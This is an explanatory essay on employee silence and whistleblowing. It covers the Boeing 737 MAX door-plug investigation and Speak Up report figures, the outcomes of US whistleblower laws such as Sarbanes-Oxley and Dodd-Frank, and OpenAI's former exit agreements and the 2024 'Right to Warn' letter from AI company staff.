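People may keep quiet because they fear punishment or because they think nothing will change, which researchers often call futility. In *Organizational Silence* (2000), Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken argued that silence can spread through a whole organisation when its managers dislike bad news and assume that staff are self-interested and that management knows best. Such managers centralise decisions and create few ways for staff to disagree. As employees compare experiences, they come to share the belief that raising problems is dangerous and not worth the effort.

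That paper offered a theory but no data of its own. In *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), Milliken, Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees, and 85% recalled at least one time they had felt unable to raise a concern with a boss. About a quarter thought speaking up would be futile, and a similar share feared punishment. Others worried about being seen as troublemakers or damaging a working relationship. The sample is far too small to show how common each reason is elsewhere.

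James Detert and Amy Edmondson, whose hospital study linked openness to higher error counts, looked at beliefs that people bring to work whatever their current boss is like. For *Implicit Voice Theories* (2011), they began with interviews at a large technology company, then developed survey measures and tested them on other groups. They measured five beliefs:

- The boss will take criticism of a process as personal criticism.
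- You need solid data or a solution before you speak.
- You should not go over your boss's head.
- You should not embarrass your boss in front of others.
- Speaking up damages your career.

People who held these beliefs more strongly said they stayed silent more, even after the researchers accounted for other influences. Because the same people described both their beliefs and their silence, the studies can't firmly establish that the beliefs caused the silence. If they do, better managers won't quickly get everyone to speak up. The belief that speaking up requires solid data is especially harmful in a factory or design office, where an early warning may be no more than an engineer's unease about a test result.

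Fear and futility also seem to have different effects. *Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work* (2021), by Elad Sherf, Michael Parke and Sofya Isaakyan, combined results from many earlier studies. It found that how often people spoke up was more closely related to whether they thought it would have an impact, while how much they held back was more closely related to whether they felt safe. A company could therefore remove much of the fear and still hear little, because staff don't expect it to act.

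The panel found signs of both fear and futility at Boeing. Employees distrusted Speak Up's anonymity and the managers who investigated their own staff, which points to fear. They also lacked feedback and doubted the reforms, which points to futility. The studies of unemployment benefits could detect only fear, since a bigger benefit doesn't make a manager more likely to fix anything.

### The missing bolts

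On 5 January 2024, a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX at about 14,800 feet. The plug is a panel that fills an opening in the fuselage where some versions of the aircraft have an exit. Seven passengers and a flight attendant suffered minor injuries. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) traced the cause to Boeing's Renton factory. According to its report, *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025), workers had removed four bolts to open the plug for a repair to nearby rivets, and nobody put them back. Nobody recorded the removal as required, so no inspector checked the work.

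For at least ten years, Boeing staff had struggled to follow the instructions for removing parts, and senior leaders knew of problems with both the instructions and on-the-job training. When the aircraft was in production in September 2023, one Boeing risk review was examining training and Speak Up reports and another was examining the instructions, but neither finished in time to change how the factory worked. At least some of the relevant information had come through Speak Up, so more reports alone would probably not have prevented the loss of the plug.

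Silence may still have hampered the investigation. None of the workers the NTSB interviewed said they knew who had opened the plug. Several were comfortable raising concerns with managers, but others feared being seen as troublemakers or facing reprisal. The NTSB noted that such fear would discourage anyone who knew more from saying so.

The NTSB planned a wider survey of Boeing's safety culture for 1 October 2024, but about two weeks before the launch the machinists' union began a seven-week strike. In December the NTSB dropped the survey because answers given then would not accurately describe the factory in September 2023. It concluded that it couldn't assess Boeing's safety culture or say whether harmful pressure existed on the production line, and recommended that the FAA set up an independent panel to review the culture in full.

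### What a jump in reports can mean

Boeing received over 500% more reports in the first two months of 2024 than in the same period of 2023, according to its *Chief Aerospace Safety Officer Report* (2024). Boeing's *2025 Chief Aerospace Safety Officer Report* (2025) gave an increase of 220% for the whole of 2024 and said that reporting had "nearly quadrupled" between 2023 and 2025.

Together these figures give a rough timeline. The table assumes that staff filed reports evenly through 2023 and that all three figures count the same thing.

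| Period | Reports per month (2023 average = 100) |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 100 |
| January–February 2024 | 600 or more |
| March–December 2024 | about 260 or fewer |
| 2025 | just under 400 |

The early peak looks much more like a response to publicity than a rise in defects, which can't have become six times as common in the weeks after the accident. Staff who had seen the news seem to have reported worries they already had. They may also have looked harder at their work and noticed faults they would previously have missed. In the reporting equation, closer attention raises the share of incidents witnessed, while trust raises the reporting rate.

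The effect of publicity alone usually fades. The extra tips that followed OSHA's press releases disappeared after about six months, whereas reports at Boeing remained well above their 2023 level and apparently rose again in 2025. That is some evidence of a lasting change, but the publicity never really ended, because Boeing kept promoting the channel, gave safety and quality training to nearly 160,000 employees in 2024, and stopped work for group discussions of safety.

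More defects may still partly explain the later figures. Boeing delivered 348 commercial aircraft in 2024, down from 528 in 2023, so defects per aircraft would have had to rise almost fivefold to explain that year's growth in reports. Deliveries are only a rough guide to factory work, however, and Speak Up also covers Boeing's defence business. In 2025 deliveries recovered to 600, the most since 2018, according to Boeing (2026). Reports per aircraft fell by about a quarter that year, even though total reports rose.

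Staff may also have switched channels. Suppose they raise 1,000 concerns a year, 900 with managers and 100 through Speak Up. If 220 of the 900 move to Speak Up, its count rises by 220% even though no one who had been silent has spoken up. The switch would still help Boeing, because Speak Up records concerns that managers may not, but the increase would reveal little about hidden problems. The panel's finding that most staff went to their managers makes this explanation quite plausible.

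If staff saw the same number of problems as before and did not switch channels or file duplicates, a 220% rise in reports would mean that they had previously reported at most 31% of what they saw, because the new reporting rate can't exceed 100%. A company that treats such a rise as proof of trust is also conceding that it used to hear about less than a third of the problems its staff saw.

Radical Compliance's *Boeing's Report on Speakup Culture* points out that Boeing did not disclose the actual number of reports. Without it, nobody outside can calculate reports per employee or compare Boeing with NAVEX's benchmark. Four kinds of data would help separate the explanations:

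| Measure | More defects | More trust | Publicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports per employee, by site | Rise where other quality measures worsen | Rise and stay high, even where quality is stable | Rise at most sites at once, then fall |
| Share of reporters who give their names | Little change | Rises | Little change |
| Substantiation rate | Steady or higher | Steady or slightly lower | Falls, with more duplicates and old complaints |
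| Repeat reporters | More, as the same people meet more faults | More, because the first report went well | Few |

None of these measures is conclusive alone. Trust can lower the substantiation rate, since people who feel safe will report doubtful cases too. It can also raise the rate by making people more willing to give their names, because investigators confirm named reports more often than anonymous ones. Boeing should therefore calculate the rate separately for each group. Repeat reporting is probably the best test of whether employees think speaking up is futile, since someone who reports once and sees nothing happen is unlikely to try again. Boeing gives employees a private dashboard for tracking their reports, so it may be able to count returning users without learning who they are.

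Boeing could also compare reports with measures that don't depend on anyone's willingness to speak. After the accident, it chose six indicators with the FAA's help, including hours of rework per aircraft and the number of defects that got past its checks. If reports rise while rework falls, the likelier explanation is that employees are more willing to speak up. The number of reports will be harder to interpret from 2026 because Boeing bought Spirit AeroSystems, its 737 fuselage supplier, in December 2025 and gained thousands of employees who can file reports.

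### The reforms and the people who dispute them

The FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of them addressed to Boeing alone, according to the FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024). Boeing no longer sends Speak Up reports to the reporter's direct manager, which addresses the fear of retaliation. It also lets reporters follow the status of their case and shows staff data on the volume and outcomes of reports, which addresses the sense that speaking up is futile. However, the panel had objected to managers investigating anyone in their own reporting chain, and excluding only the direct manager may still allow that manager's boss to investigate.

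The best public evidence that conditions have improved is a survey of unit members that an outside company runs with FAA oversight. The share who perceived interference in the past 12 months fell from 13.9% in 2022 to 12.1% in 2023 and 8.9% in 2024. Unlike the Speak Up total, these figures are shares of a known number of people. Boeing sent the 2024 survey to more than 900 employees and 67% replied, so 8.9% is about 54 people. Employees who feared reprisal may have been less likely to reply. If a fifth of the non-respondents had perceived interference, the overall rate would be about 12.6%. For 2025, Boeing reports a 62% response rate and a statistically significant improvement since 2022, but not the percentage who perceived interference.

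The FAA found interference during part of the same period. In September 2025, it proposed fining Boeing about $3.1 million for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. In one case, the FAA said, a Boeing employee had pressed a unit member to approve a 737 MAX to meet the company's delivery schedule, even though the unit member had judged that the aircraft did not meet the standards.

Several whistleblowers dispute that Boeing protects people who speak up. Sam Salehpour, a quality engineer, told a Senate subcommittee in April 2024 that workers had improperly closed gaps in the fuselage of the 787, and that managers had threatened him and moved him to another programme after he objected. Boeing rejected his claims about the aircraft and said it strictly prohibits retaliation. John Barnett, a former quality manager at the South Carolina plant, had been pursuing a retaliation claim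 since 2017 when he died in March 2024, before he had finished giving testimony. Fox Business' *Boeing employees' safety, quality concerns surge dramatically in wake of incidents* reported Boeing's 500% figure alongside a whistleblower's call to ground every 787.

These accounts don't show how often Boeing retaliates, but the growth in Speak Up reports doesn't refute them, because managers can still punish some of the staff who use the channel even as its use grows. David Calhoun, then Boeing's chief executive, told senators in June 2024 that the company had disciplined people for retaliating, but he couldn't say how many. Publishing the number of retaliation complaints each year, and how many Boeing upheld, would test its claim more directly than the number of reports.

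Both Boeing and the FAA say that conditions have changed since then. After the accident, the FAA capped 737 MAX production at 38 a month, according to WBHM's *NTSB faults Boeing for lack of safety protocols*. In June 2025, the agency told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that it had "fundamentally changed" how it oversees Boeing. By November 2026, Boeing was working with the FAA to raise production. Don Ruhmann, Boeing's chief aerospace safety officer, told a conference that month that managers who rely only on dashboards and reports can lose touch, because difficult information usually comes up first on the factory floor. He added that staff who feel heard, respected and protected will keep coming forward, according to Reuters' *Boeing to stay close to factory floor for tough safety information* (2026).

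The day before he spoke, Boeing's commercial division announced it would cut 5% of its workforce. Managers can use job cuts to remove people who have reported problems without mentioning those reports, and the panel had already named furlough rankings as a possible means of retaliation.

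## What US whistleblower laws for company fraud achieved after 2002

In 2002, employees who report fraud at listed US companies gained the right to file a retaliation claim, for example if they think the company used job cuts to punish them. The law followed frauds at Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom that employees had helped to expose. In 2010 Congress added financial rewards for people who report fraud. Researchers have since tried to measure how the two laws affected fraud and the people who reported it.

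### Protection in 2002, rewards in 2010

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires listed companies to have a channel for accounting concerns, overseen by their audit committees. It also forbids them to dismiss, demote, suspend, threaten or harass employees for reporting what they reasonably believe to be criminal fraud or a breach of securities law. Employees are protected even if they only tell a supervisor. An employee who proves retaliation can get her job back, with lost pay and compensation for other harm.

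Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pays whistleblowers for information. According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), someone who volunteers original information that leads to a successful case with penalties above $1 million receives between 10% and 30% of the money collected. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024) put total awards since the programme began at more than $2.2 billion.

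Dodd-Frank also created a stronger remedy for retaliation. Employees can go straight to federal court, have years to do so instead of months, and can recover twice their lost pay. But the remedy covers only people who have reported to the SEC. Paul Somers, a vice-president at the data-centre owner Digital Realty Trust, told senior managers about suspected securities violations, and the company dismissed him before he had contacted the SEC. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that he did not meet the Act's definition of a whistleblower. The SEC had interpreted the Act more broadly in its own rules.

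Suppose two accountants each lose $300,000 in pay over two years after reporting the same fraud. One wrote to the SEC before her manager fired her, so she can claim double that amount, $600,000, in court. The other told only the audit committee, so she can claim $300,000 under Sarbanes-Oxley and has to act within months. A lawyer would therefore tell any employee with evidence of fraud to contact the SEC early, even if she expects the company to fix the problem. Politics and Rights Review's *Whistleblower Protection Should Follow the Warning* (2026) argues that the law should protect the warning whichever channel the worker chose.

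### A retaliation claim step by step

An employee who claims retaliation under Sarbanes-Oxley must file with OSHA within 180 days. Congress doubled the limit from 90 days in 2010.

OSHA first checks whether the complaint meets the law's basic requirements. It then asks the employer to respond, lets the employee reply, and may interview witnesses and review documents. OSHA's regulations allow 90 days for this, but in 2018 a decision took 272 days on average across all the whistleblower laws it enforces, according to the employment law firm Ogletree Deakins.

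The burden of proof has two steps. The employee must show that her report was probably a "contributing factor" in the company's action against her. If she succeeds, the company must show by "clear and convincing evidence", a much higher standard, that it would have done the same without the report. Suppose a bank dismisses 20 people from a department of 200, and emails show that managers discussed one woman's report when they drew up the list. She has probably met her burden. The bank could still win with strong evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway, such as a ranking that predates her report. Drafters of whistleblower bills for AI companies have copied this test.

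If OSHA finds reasonable cause to believe the employee's complaint, it can order the company to reinstate her. Either side can then ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge at the Department of Labor, appeal to the department's review board, and then go to a federal appeals court. GAO, Congress's audit office, found that hearings took about nine months on average in fiscal year 2007. Cases before the review board took from 30 days to more than five years.

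Employees can also start again in federal court and ask for a jury if the department has not made a final decision within 180 days. At OSHA's average speed in 2018, many would have had that option before the investigator finished.

### How seldom OSHA rules for employees

Early commentators expected a great deal of Sarbanes-Oxley, and one campaigner for whistleblowers called it "the promised land". In *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007), law professor Richard Moberly collected every decision from the Act's first three years, more than 700 in all. OSHA found for the employee in 13 of the 361 cases it decided (3.6%), and administrative law judges did so in 6 of 93 appeals (6.5%).

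Most employees lost before anyone considered why the company dismissed them. OSHA rejected 66.7% of cases, and judges rejected 95.2%, because they broke a procedural rule or fell outside the law's scope. A third of the employees who lost before a judge had missed the 90-day deadline. Judges also refused to protect people who worked for private contractors or subsidiaries of listed companies, and sometimes people who reported general fraud rather than fraud on shareholders.

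When OSHA reached the question of cause, it found for the employee in 10.7% of cases, while judges did so in 55.6%. Moberly concluded that OSHA was misapplying a test meant to favour employees, partly because it lacked money for investigations. The comparison is only weak evidence, because just six employees won before judges, so the 55.6% comes from about ten cases. Employees who appealed that far may also have had stronger evidence than the rest.

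Congress and the courts have since removed some of these obstacles. Besides doubling the deadline, Congress extended protection to staff of subsidiaries, and in 2014 the Supreme Court extended it to employees of private contractors, according to National Law Review. But OSHA did not start ruling for more employees. The Center for Public Integrity (2011) counted 21 findings for employees and 1,211 dismissals from 2002 to May 2011. If its count is comparable to Moberly's, OSHA ruled for only about eight employees in the six years after his study period.

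The latest official breakdown by law covers the six fiscal years to September 2023. The table adds up OSHA's yearly figures for Sarbanes-Oxley from that breakdown.

| Outcome at OSHA, fiscal years 2018–2023 | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| OSHA found for the employee | 9 | 1.1% |
| The parties settled | 156 | 19.4% |
| OSHA dismissed the complaint | 466 | 58.0% |
| The employee moved the case to federal court | 89 | 11.1% |
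| The employee withdrew | 83 | 10.3% |

The 1.1% figure makes the law look weaker than it is, because companies have good reason to settle claims they expect to lose. About one employee in five won or settled, though OSHA's table doesn't show how much the settlements were worth. In one outright win, OSHA ordered ExxonMobil in October 2022 to reinstate two employees it had fired on suspicion of leaking information to *The Wall Street Journal*, EHS Daily Advisor reported.

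Many of the dismissed claims were probably weak. In the Hamburg experiment, legal protection led to many false reports from people who expected to lose their jobs. But OSHA has also missed good claims through poor investigation. Safety+Health's *OIG report criticizes OSHA's whistleblower program* describes an official audit that found about 80% of investigations under three whistleblower laws in the year to October 2009 lacked at least one essential element. According to the law firm Conn Maciel Carey's *Proposed Changes to DOL's Administration of Whistleblower Protections*, OSHA's whistleblower staff later fell from 145 in 2023 to 114 in 2025, while the agency opened 3,352 cases in 2025, compared with an average of 3,027 a year from 2018 to 2023. OSHA's budget proposal for 2027 would move claims under Sarbanes-Oxley and other non-safety laws, along with 38 of those 114 staff, to a new civil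 rights office.

An outsider can therefore learn little about a company from its record of retaliation claims. OSHA opened 106 Sarbanes-Oxley cases in fiscal year 2023. The US has several thousand listed companies, so almost none of them had a case that year, however they treated people who reported misconduct. A dismissed claim is also weak evidence that the company treated the employee fairly, because OSHA may never have examined why she lost her job.

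### Thirteen years of Murray v. UBS

Trevor Murray wrote research for UBS, a securities firm, on bonds backed by commercial mortgages. SEC regulations required him to certify that his reports were independent. In December 2011 and January 2012, he told his supervisor that two leaders of the trading desk were pressing him to support their business strategy. According to Justia's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2024), the supervisor told him to write what the business wanted and later recommended removing him, despite having recently given him a strong review. UBS dismissed Murray about a month after he told his supervisor about the pressure for the second time.

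A jury awarded Murray $903,300. The federal appeals court in New York threw out the verdict in 2022 because the judge had not told the jurors that Murray had to prove "retaliatory intent". In February 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision. It held that an employee doesn't have to prove that the employer acted out of hostility, only that the report contributed to the dismissal. The ruling also protects whistleblowers whose managers feel no hostility and dismiss them because it is easier to keep staff who cause no trouble.

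Lawyers for employers played down the change. In *No Retaliatory Intent Required?*, Neal, Fink and Vest (2024) argued that employees still have to prove intentional discrimination, as they do under other employment laws.

Murray lost again in February 2025, on a narrower point. The trial judge had told jurors that a contributing factor is one that "tended to affect in any way" the decision to dismiss him. In the Second Circuit's *Murray v. UBS Sec., LLC* (2025), two of the three appeals judges held that this was too broad, because the report must actually have helped to cause the dismissal. In their example, a company asks a lawyer about the risk of being sued before it dismisses a whistleblower for other reasons, so the report affects how the company dismisses the employee but does not cause the dismissal. Courts in most other parts of the country had used the trial judge's wording, though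 not in jury instructions.

The decision wiped out the award and a further $1.77 million for Murray's legal bills, according to Insurance Journal's *UBS Whistleblower Verdict Thrown Out Despite Supreme Court Win* (2025). On 24 November 2025, the Supreme Court refused to hear the case again, according to SCOTUSblog's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2025). Murray had no right to any money more than 13 years after UBS dismissed him, even though he had won at trial and in the Supreme Court.

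### Whether companies committed less fraud

Even if employees rarely win, the laws could reduce fraud by making managers worry that somebody will report them. Some evidence for this comes from *The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting*, in which Jaron Wilde found that companies misreported less and avoided tax less aggressively after employees made allegations. However, employees are most likely to speak up when misreporting is at its worst, so part of the later fall could be a return to normal. The study also can't show whether the law improved behavior at companies that never faced an allegation.

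*Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (Berger and Lee, 2022) tested that wider effect. Dodd-Frank's rewards applied to all listed companies at almost the same time, so there was no obvious comparison group, but Berger and Lee used state laws to find one. By 2010, 17 states and the District of Columbia had laws that rewarded people for exposing fraud against the state, including financial fraud. If a state's pension fund owned shares in a company that falsified its accounts, an employee could argue that the company had defrauded the state.

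Employees of companies in which those pension funds held shares could thus already seek rewards for reporting fraud. At other companies, this opportunity was mostly new when the SEC's programme began in 2011. If rewards deter fraud, the risk of fraud should have fallen more at those other companies.

Berger and Lee found this using the F-score, a formula that estimates from a company's published accounts how likely it is to have manipulated them. In the newly exposed group, the estimated probability of fraud fell by 12% to 22% relative to the others, depending on the model. A company with a 10% probability would fall to between 7.8% and 8.8%. In a separate test, the state laws themselves cut the probability by 11.5%, and by more where the rewards were larger, which makes it more likely that the money had an effect.

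The F-score estimates the risk of fraud from a company's accounts, so it would fall whether managers who feared a whistleblower stopped cheating or cheated in ways that looked less suspicious. Companies that attract state pension funds may also have responded differently to other parts of Dodd-Frank. However, the comparison group gained some extra exposure in 2011 too, so the estimate may be too low.

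Berger and Lee multiply 17%, the middle of their range for the reduction in fraud, by 11.2%, an earlier version of Dyck, Morse and Zingales's estimate of the share of large listed companies engaged in fraud. This implies that the rewards prevented fraud at 1.9% of large companies, about one in 53. That figure is subject to the uncertainty in both studies, and Berger and Lee did not estimate the costs of the rewards.

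Whistleblowers also seem to help regulators after a fraud has happened. *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (Call, Martin and colleagues, 2018) combined government records of employee allegations with all US enforcement actions for financial misrepresentation. Where a whistleblower was involved, regulators began proceedings sooner, companies and employees paid larger penalties, and guilty executives received longer prison sentences. Inside evidence could explain all of these differences, but serious frauds probably draw both more whistleblowers and heavier punishment, so the association doesn't show how much the whistleblowers contributed.

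### What happened to the people who reported

In a 2010 study, Dyck, Morse and Zingales examined who exposed alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed about 17% of them, more than auditors or the SEC did. Of the 17 employees whose careers that study traced, 82% were fired, quit under pressure or ended up with very different duties, according to Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021) in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*.

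Seventeen people is a small sample, and their cases were among the most public frauds of the period. Dey and colleagues studied a much larger group, people who sued under the False Claims Act. This law, passed in 1863 when suppliers were cheating the Union Army, lets a private person sue a company for defrauding the federal government and keep 15% to 30% of what the government recovers. Unlike tips to the SEC, these lawsuits eventually become public, so researchers can identify the people who brought them.

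Dey and colleagues identified about 1,600 employees from more than 5,000 lawsuits filed between 1994 and 2012. According to the employees' court papers, more than a third of the cases involved dismissal, about 16% harassment, 10% threats and 6% demotion, and only 21% involved no retaliation. Most companies ignored the problem when the employee raised it, and just 6% opened an internal investigation.

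These are one side's claims in a lawsuit, and they come from a group in which internal reporting had usually failed, since an employee whose company investigated and fixed the problem had little reason to sue. We therefore can't use the 6% to estimate how often companies investigate internal reports in general.

Whistleblowers' later careers went better than their early treatment suggests. Dey and colleagues found 89 of the whistleblowers on a professional networking site. They had found new work within about a year on average. The next job was as good as the old one or better for 52% and worse for 10%, while 21% became self-employed. About eight years after filing, 58% had an equal or better job, but 42% were working in a different industry. People who keep an online profile are probably doing better than those who don't, so these figures may overstate how well whistleblowers did overall.

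Dey and colleagues also used public records to compare each of up to 1,168 whistleblowers with a coworker of the same gender and similar age and position. One, five and ten years after filing, the whistleblowers' annual income was 7.3% to 8.6% ($5,500 to $6,500) lower than their coworkers'. They were more likely to face court judgments and liens (legal claims on their property) in the short term, but they were no more likely to go bankrupt and not meaningfully more likely to divorce.

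This comparison measures income by the median for the neighbourhood where a person lived. A whistleblower who lost half her salary but stayed in her house would show no loss, so the real losses could be much larger. In *How Costly is Whistleblowing?*, Dey and colleagues also report that rank-and-file employees bore most of the losses, while middle and senior managers had no substantial ones.

Dey and colleagues estimated the expected reward at about $140,000, enough to cover a loss of $6,500 a year for 21 years. But that figure is an average over very different outcomes. One former Pfizer employee received about $51.5 million for exposing the illegal marketing of a drug, while many other whistleblowers presumably received nothing and still bore the cost of reporting.

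### Whether rewards drain internal channels

Companies objected to Dodd-Frank's rewards because employees don't have to report internally first. Many companies had spent years building the internal channels that Sarbanes-Oxley required, and they feared staff would go straight to the SEC. The SEC tried to address this by allowing larger awards for people who had also used their company's channel. Two of its five commissioners voted against the final rules. Britain rejected rewards partly on the same grounds (Iwasaki 2018, *Effects of External Whistleblower Rewards on Internal Reporting*).

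Most people who claim rewards seem to have told their employer first. Iwasaki cites interviews with employees who had sued drug companies, in which 18 of 22 had reported internally, and a count by a whistleblowers' organisation in which 96 of 107 had. The SEC found that about 83% of the insiders who received awards had either reported internally or understood that their supervisors already knew. All three figures leave out people who reported internally and were satisfied, so they don't rule out that rewards have made internal reporting rarer.

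The share of hotline reports about accounting fell after 2010. This is consistent with the critics' view that employees were taking their evidence to the SEC instead, but it is weak evidence that they were. The share can fall even if the number of accounting reports doesn't. If a company keeps receiving 10 accounting reports a year while its total grows from 1,000 to 1,400, the share drops from 1% to 0.7%. Total hotline use was growing in these years, largely because of personnel complaints. If Berger and Lee are right, there was also less accounting fraud to report.

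Dey and colleagues provide a better test. At different times between 1994 and 2012, three federal appeals courts made rulings that increased what whistleblowers could gain under the False Claims Act. These rulings bound only the district courts in their regions. The rulings are unlikely to have depended on how much fraud local companies committed, so they work much like a natural experiment.

Whistleblowers filed 6.9% more lawsuits where the potential rewards rose. The Department of Justice spent 36.5% longer investigating the average claim, and the share of lawsuits it joined and the share that ended in a settlement each rose by about 3%. If the higher rewards had mainly attracted baseless claims, the department would be expected to have dropped more cases quickly. The share of whistleblowers who had first reported internally did not fall.

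That result covers only people who sued. Any employees who responded to higher rewards by waiting silently for a better case, or by staying out of both systems, would not appear in the data. The result also concerns changes in rewards that were already large, and economists have argued that the size of a reward could matter a great deal.

In Iwasaki's model, an employee learns of a crime that the company is about to commit or has started to commit. She can tell the compliance department, which may stop it, and if the crime goes ahead she can report it to a regulator for a reward. She dislikes the harm the crime would cause. Simplified, her choice depends on:

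gain from reporting internally = chance that it stops the crime × (value to her of avoiding the harm − reward she gives up) − cost of reporting

If the reward is very small, an employee won't go to the regulator. The company knows this, so an internal report is unlikely to stop anything. With a moderate reward, her threat to go to the regulator is credible and an internal report can work. Suppose avoiding the harm is worth $60,000 to her, an internal report has a 50% chance of stopping the crime, and making it costs her $5,000. With a reward of $20,000, she is $15,000 better off reporting internally than waiting. With a reward of $55,000, she is $2,500 worse off, so she waits for the crime to happen and collects the reward. Internal reporting therefore rises with the reward at first, then falls to zero.

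In the model, the compliance department can't be corrupted, which is optimistic given the Wells Fargo cases. An employee who expects retaliation has much more to lose by reporting internally and may report outside the company even when the reward is modest.

In Lin Nan and Ronghuo Zheng's model of whistleblower rewards, a manager discovers a defect and decides whether to tell a worker, who could fix it or report it. According to the McCombs School of Business' *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire*, managers share what they know when rewards are moderate but withhold it when rewards are very large. Fewer employees then know about defects, so both internal repairs and external reports can fall. Zheng cites the blood-testing company Theranos, where the founder tightly controlled information about devices that didn't work, as an example of the harm secrecy can do. The example doesn't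 show that rewards caused the secrecy, and the study has no field data.

Some experimental evidence suggests that people might wait to report. Scheetz and Wall found that office workers and managers who knew about Dodd-Frank seemed more inclined to delay a report. In interviews, people were confused about whether the $1 million threshold applied to the fraud or to the penalties. Someone who thinks a fraud must reach $1 million to qualify has a reason to let it grow. The participants were stating their intentions in a hypothetical case, but real claimants also delay, and the SEC reduced eight awards for it in fiscal year 2025.

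Nobody has shown at what size rewards become too large, but for most employees the sums on offer are probably well below that point. In fiscal year 2025 the SEC received about 27,000 tips, some 12,000 of them from two people. It paid just over $60 million to 48 people, down from more than $255 million to 47 people the year before. That is roughly $4,000 for each of the other 15,000 tips, though awards usually relate to tips from earlier years. Payments have also been erratic. The SEC turned down all 24 claims it decided in the first quarter of fiscal year 2026, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*, but by August it had awarded more than $88 million to 25 people. An accountant with proof of a billion-dollar fraud may still have reason to bypass the hotline and wait for a large award, but few employees have evidence like that.

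## Exit agreements and disputed dismissals at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The SEC pays a few people for reporting misconduct, but until May 2024 OpenAI gave departing employees a financial reason to stay silent. Those who refused to promise never to criticise the company could lose equity they had already earned, sometimes worth millions of dollars.

Former employees are often well placed to report what happens inside a company because their old employer can no longer dismiss or demote them, but OpenAI's exit terms gave it another way to punish them.

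### How the exit agreement worked

Equity often makes up most of technology workers' pay, as Business Insider noted in its coverage of the case. Companies usually hand it over in instalments across about four years, and each instalment "vests", or becomes the employee's property, if she still works there on a set date. If a $1.6 million grant vests evenly over four years and she leaves after two and a half, she keeps $1 million and loses the $600,000 that has not vested. Departing staff expect to lose unvested equity, but vested equity is pay for work already done. A California employment lawyer told the news site Vox that threatening to take it back was "egregious and unusual".

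OpenAI gave its staff profit participation units, a claim on future profits, instead of ordinary shares. Departing employees received a letter saying they would lose their vested units unless they signed a release of claims within 60 days, according to Vox documents quoted by the blogger Hasnain. A release of claims is normally a promise not to sue. OpenAI's version also banned signers from criticising the company for life and from admitting that the ban existed, Vox's Kelsey Piper, who had seen the agreement, wrote in May 2024. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces the passage. Anyone who signed and later broke the agreement could also lose their units.

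Many staff would therefore have discovered the ban only when they were already leaving. In two cases Vox reviewed, the departing employees had seven days to accept the documents. A court might well have refused to enforce a lifelong promise obtained this way, but a former employee could find out only by risking their units.

### The employee who refused to sign

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher in OpenAI's governance division, left in April 2024 without signing the company's exit agreement. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that he had nearly $2 million in vested equity at stake. He wrote at the time that it was about 85% of his family's net worth. California's maximum unemployment benefit was $450 a week for 26 weeks, or $11,700, so the kind of benefit increase that encouraged other US workers to complain would hardly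 have affected his choice.

After Vox published the terms, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. Getahun reported in *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements* that Altman also said he had been unaware of the provision. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that it dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

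Vox then published documents that made this harder to believe. Altman had signed incorporation papers dated 10 April 2023 that contained the equity terms, and Kwon had signed the letter with the 60-day deadline. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* took the papers to suggest that Altman did know. His signature shows he approved the papers, but executives sometimes sign long legal documents without reading all of them. In April 2025, Fortune (2025) reported a court declaration by Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, who accused Altman of lying directly to staff about how much he knew of the company's practices. Markov by then worked for Anthropic, a competitor, and filed the declaration in support of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

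No one seems to have shown that OpenAI ever cancelled vested units, so Altman's main claim may well be true. The threat could still have kept people quiet, because a company, like the supervisor in the economists' model, never has to carry out a threat that everyone obeys. The documents also let OpenAI impose a milder penalty, which was to exclude former employees from the sales of units it arranged. Because OpenAI was not publicly traded, staff could generally sell only in those sales, so a former employee who was excluded could keep all her units and be unable to turn them into cash.

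OpenAI withdrew the terms within days of the second Vox report. In a memo to former staff, it said it had not cancelled any vested units and would not do so, whether or not they had signed. It also promised to drop the ban on criticism from its standard exit papers and not to enforce existing bans, except in agreements where both sides had promised not to criticise each other.

The provision had existed for about five years. During that time, an outsider might have assumed that former OpenAI staff had little to complain about because they seldom criticised the company. The ban on mentioning the agreement made this mistake more likely, because it hid the main reason to discount their silence. Some surely had no complaints, but outsiders could not tell which ones.

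### The open letter and its four requests

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven came from OpenAI. Six people signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. They wrote that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws would not help because many of the risks they worried about were not yet illegal. They asked AI companies to make four commitments:

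1. Don't make or enforce agreements that ban criticism about risks, and don't punish such criticism by taking away vested pay.
2. Give current and former staff an anonymous way to raise concerns about risks with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. Support open criticism, and let staff take concerns about risks to the public as well as to those three bodies, provided they protect trade secrets.
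4. Don't retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The last request is the hardest for a company to accept, because an employee and her employer may disagree about whether the other channels have failed. The signatories conceded that staff should first use an adequate anonymous process once one existed, and claimed the right to go public only until then.

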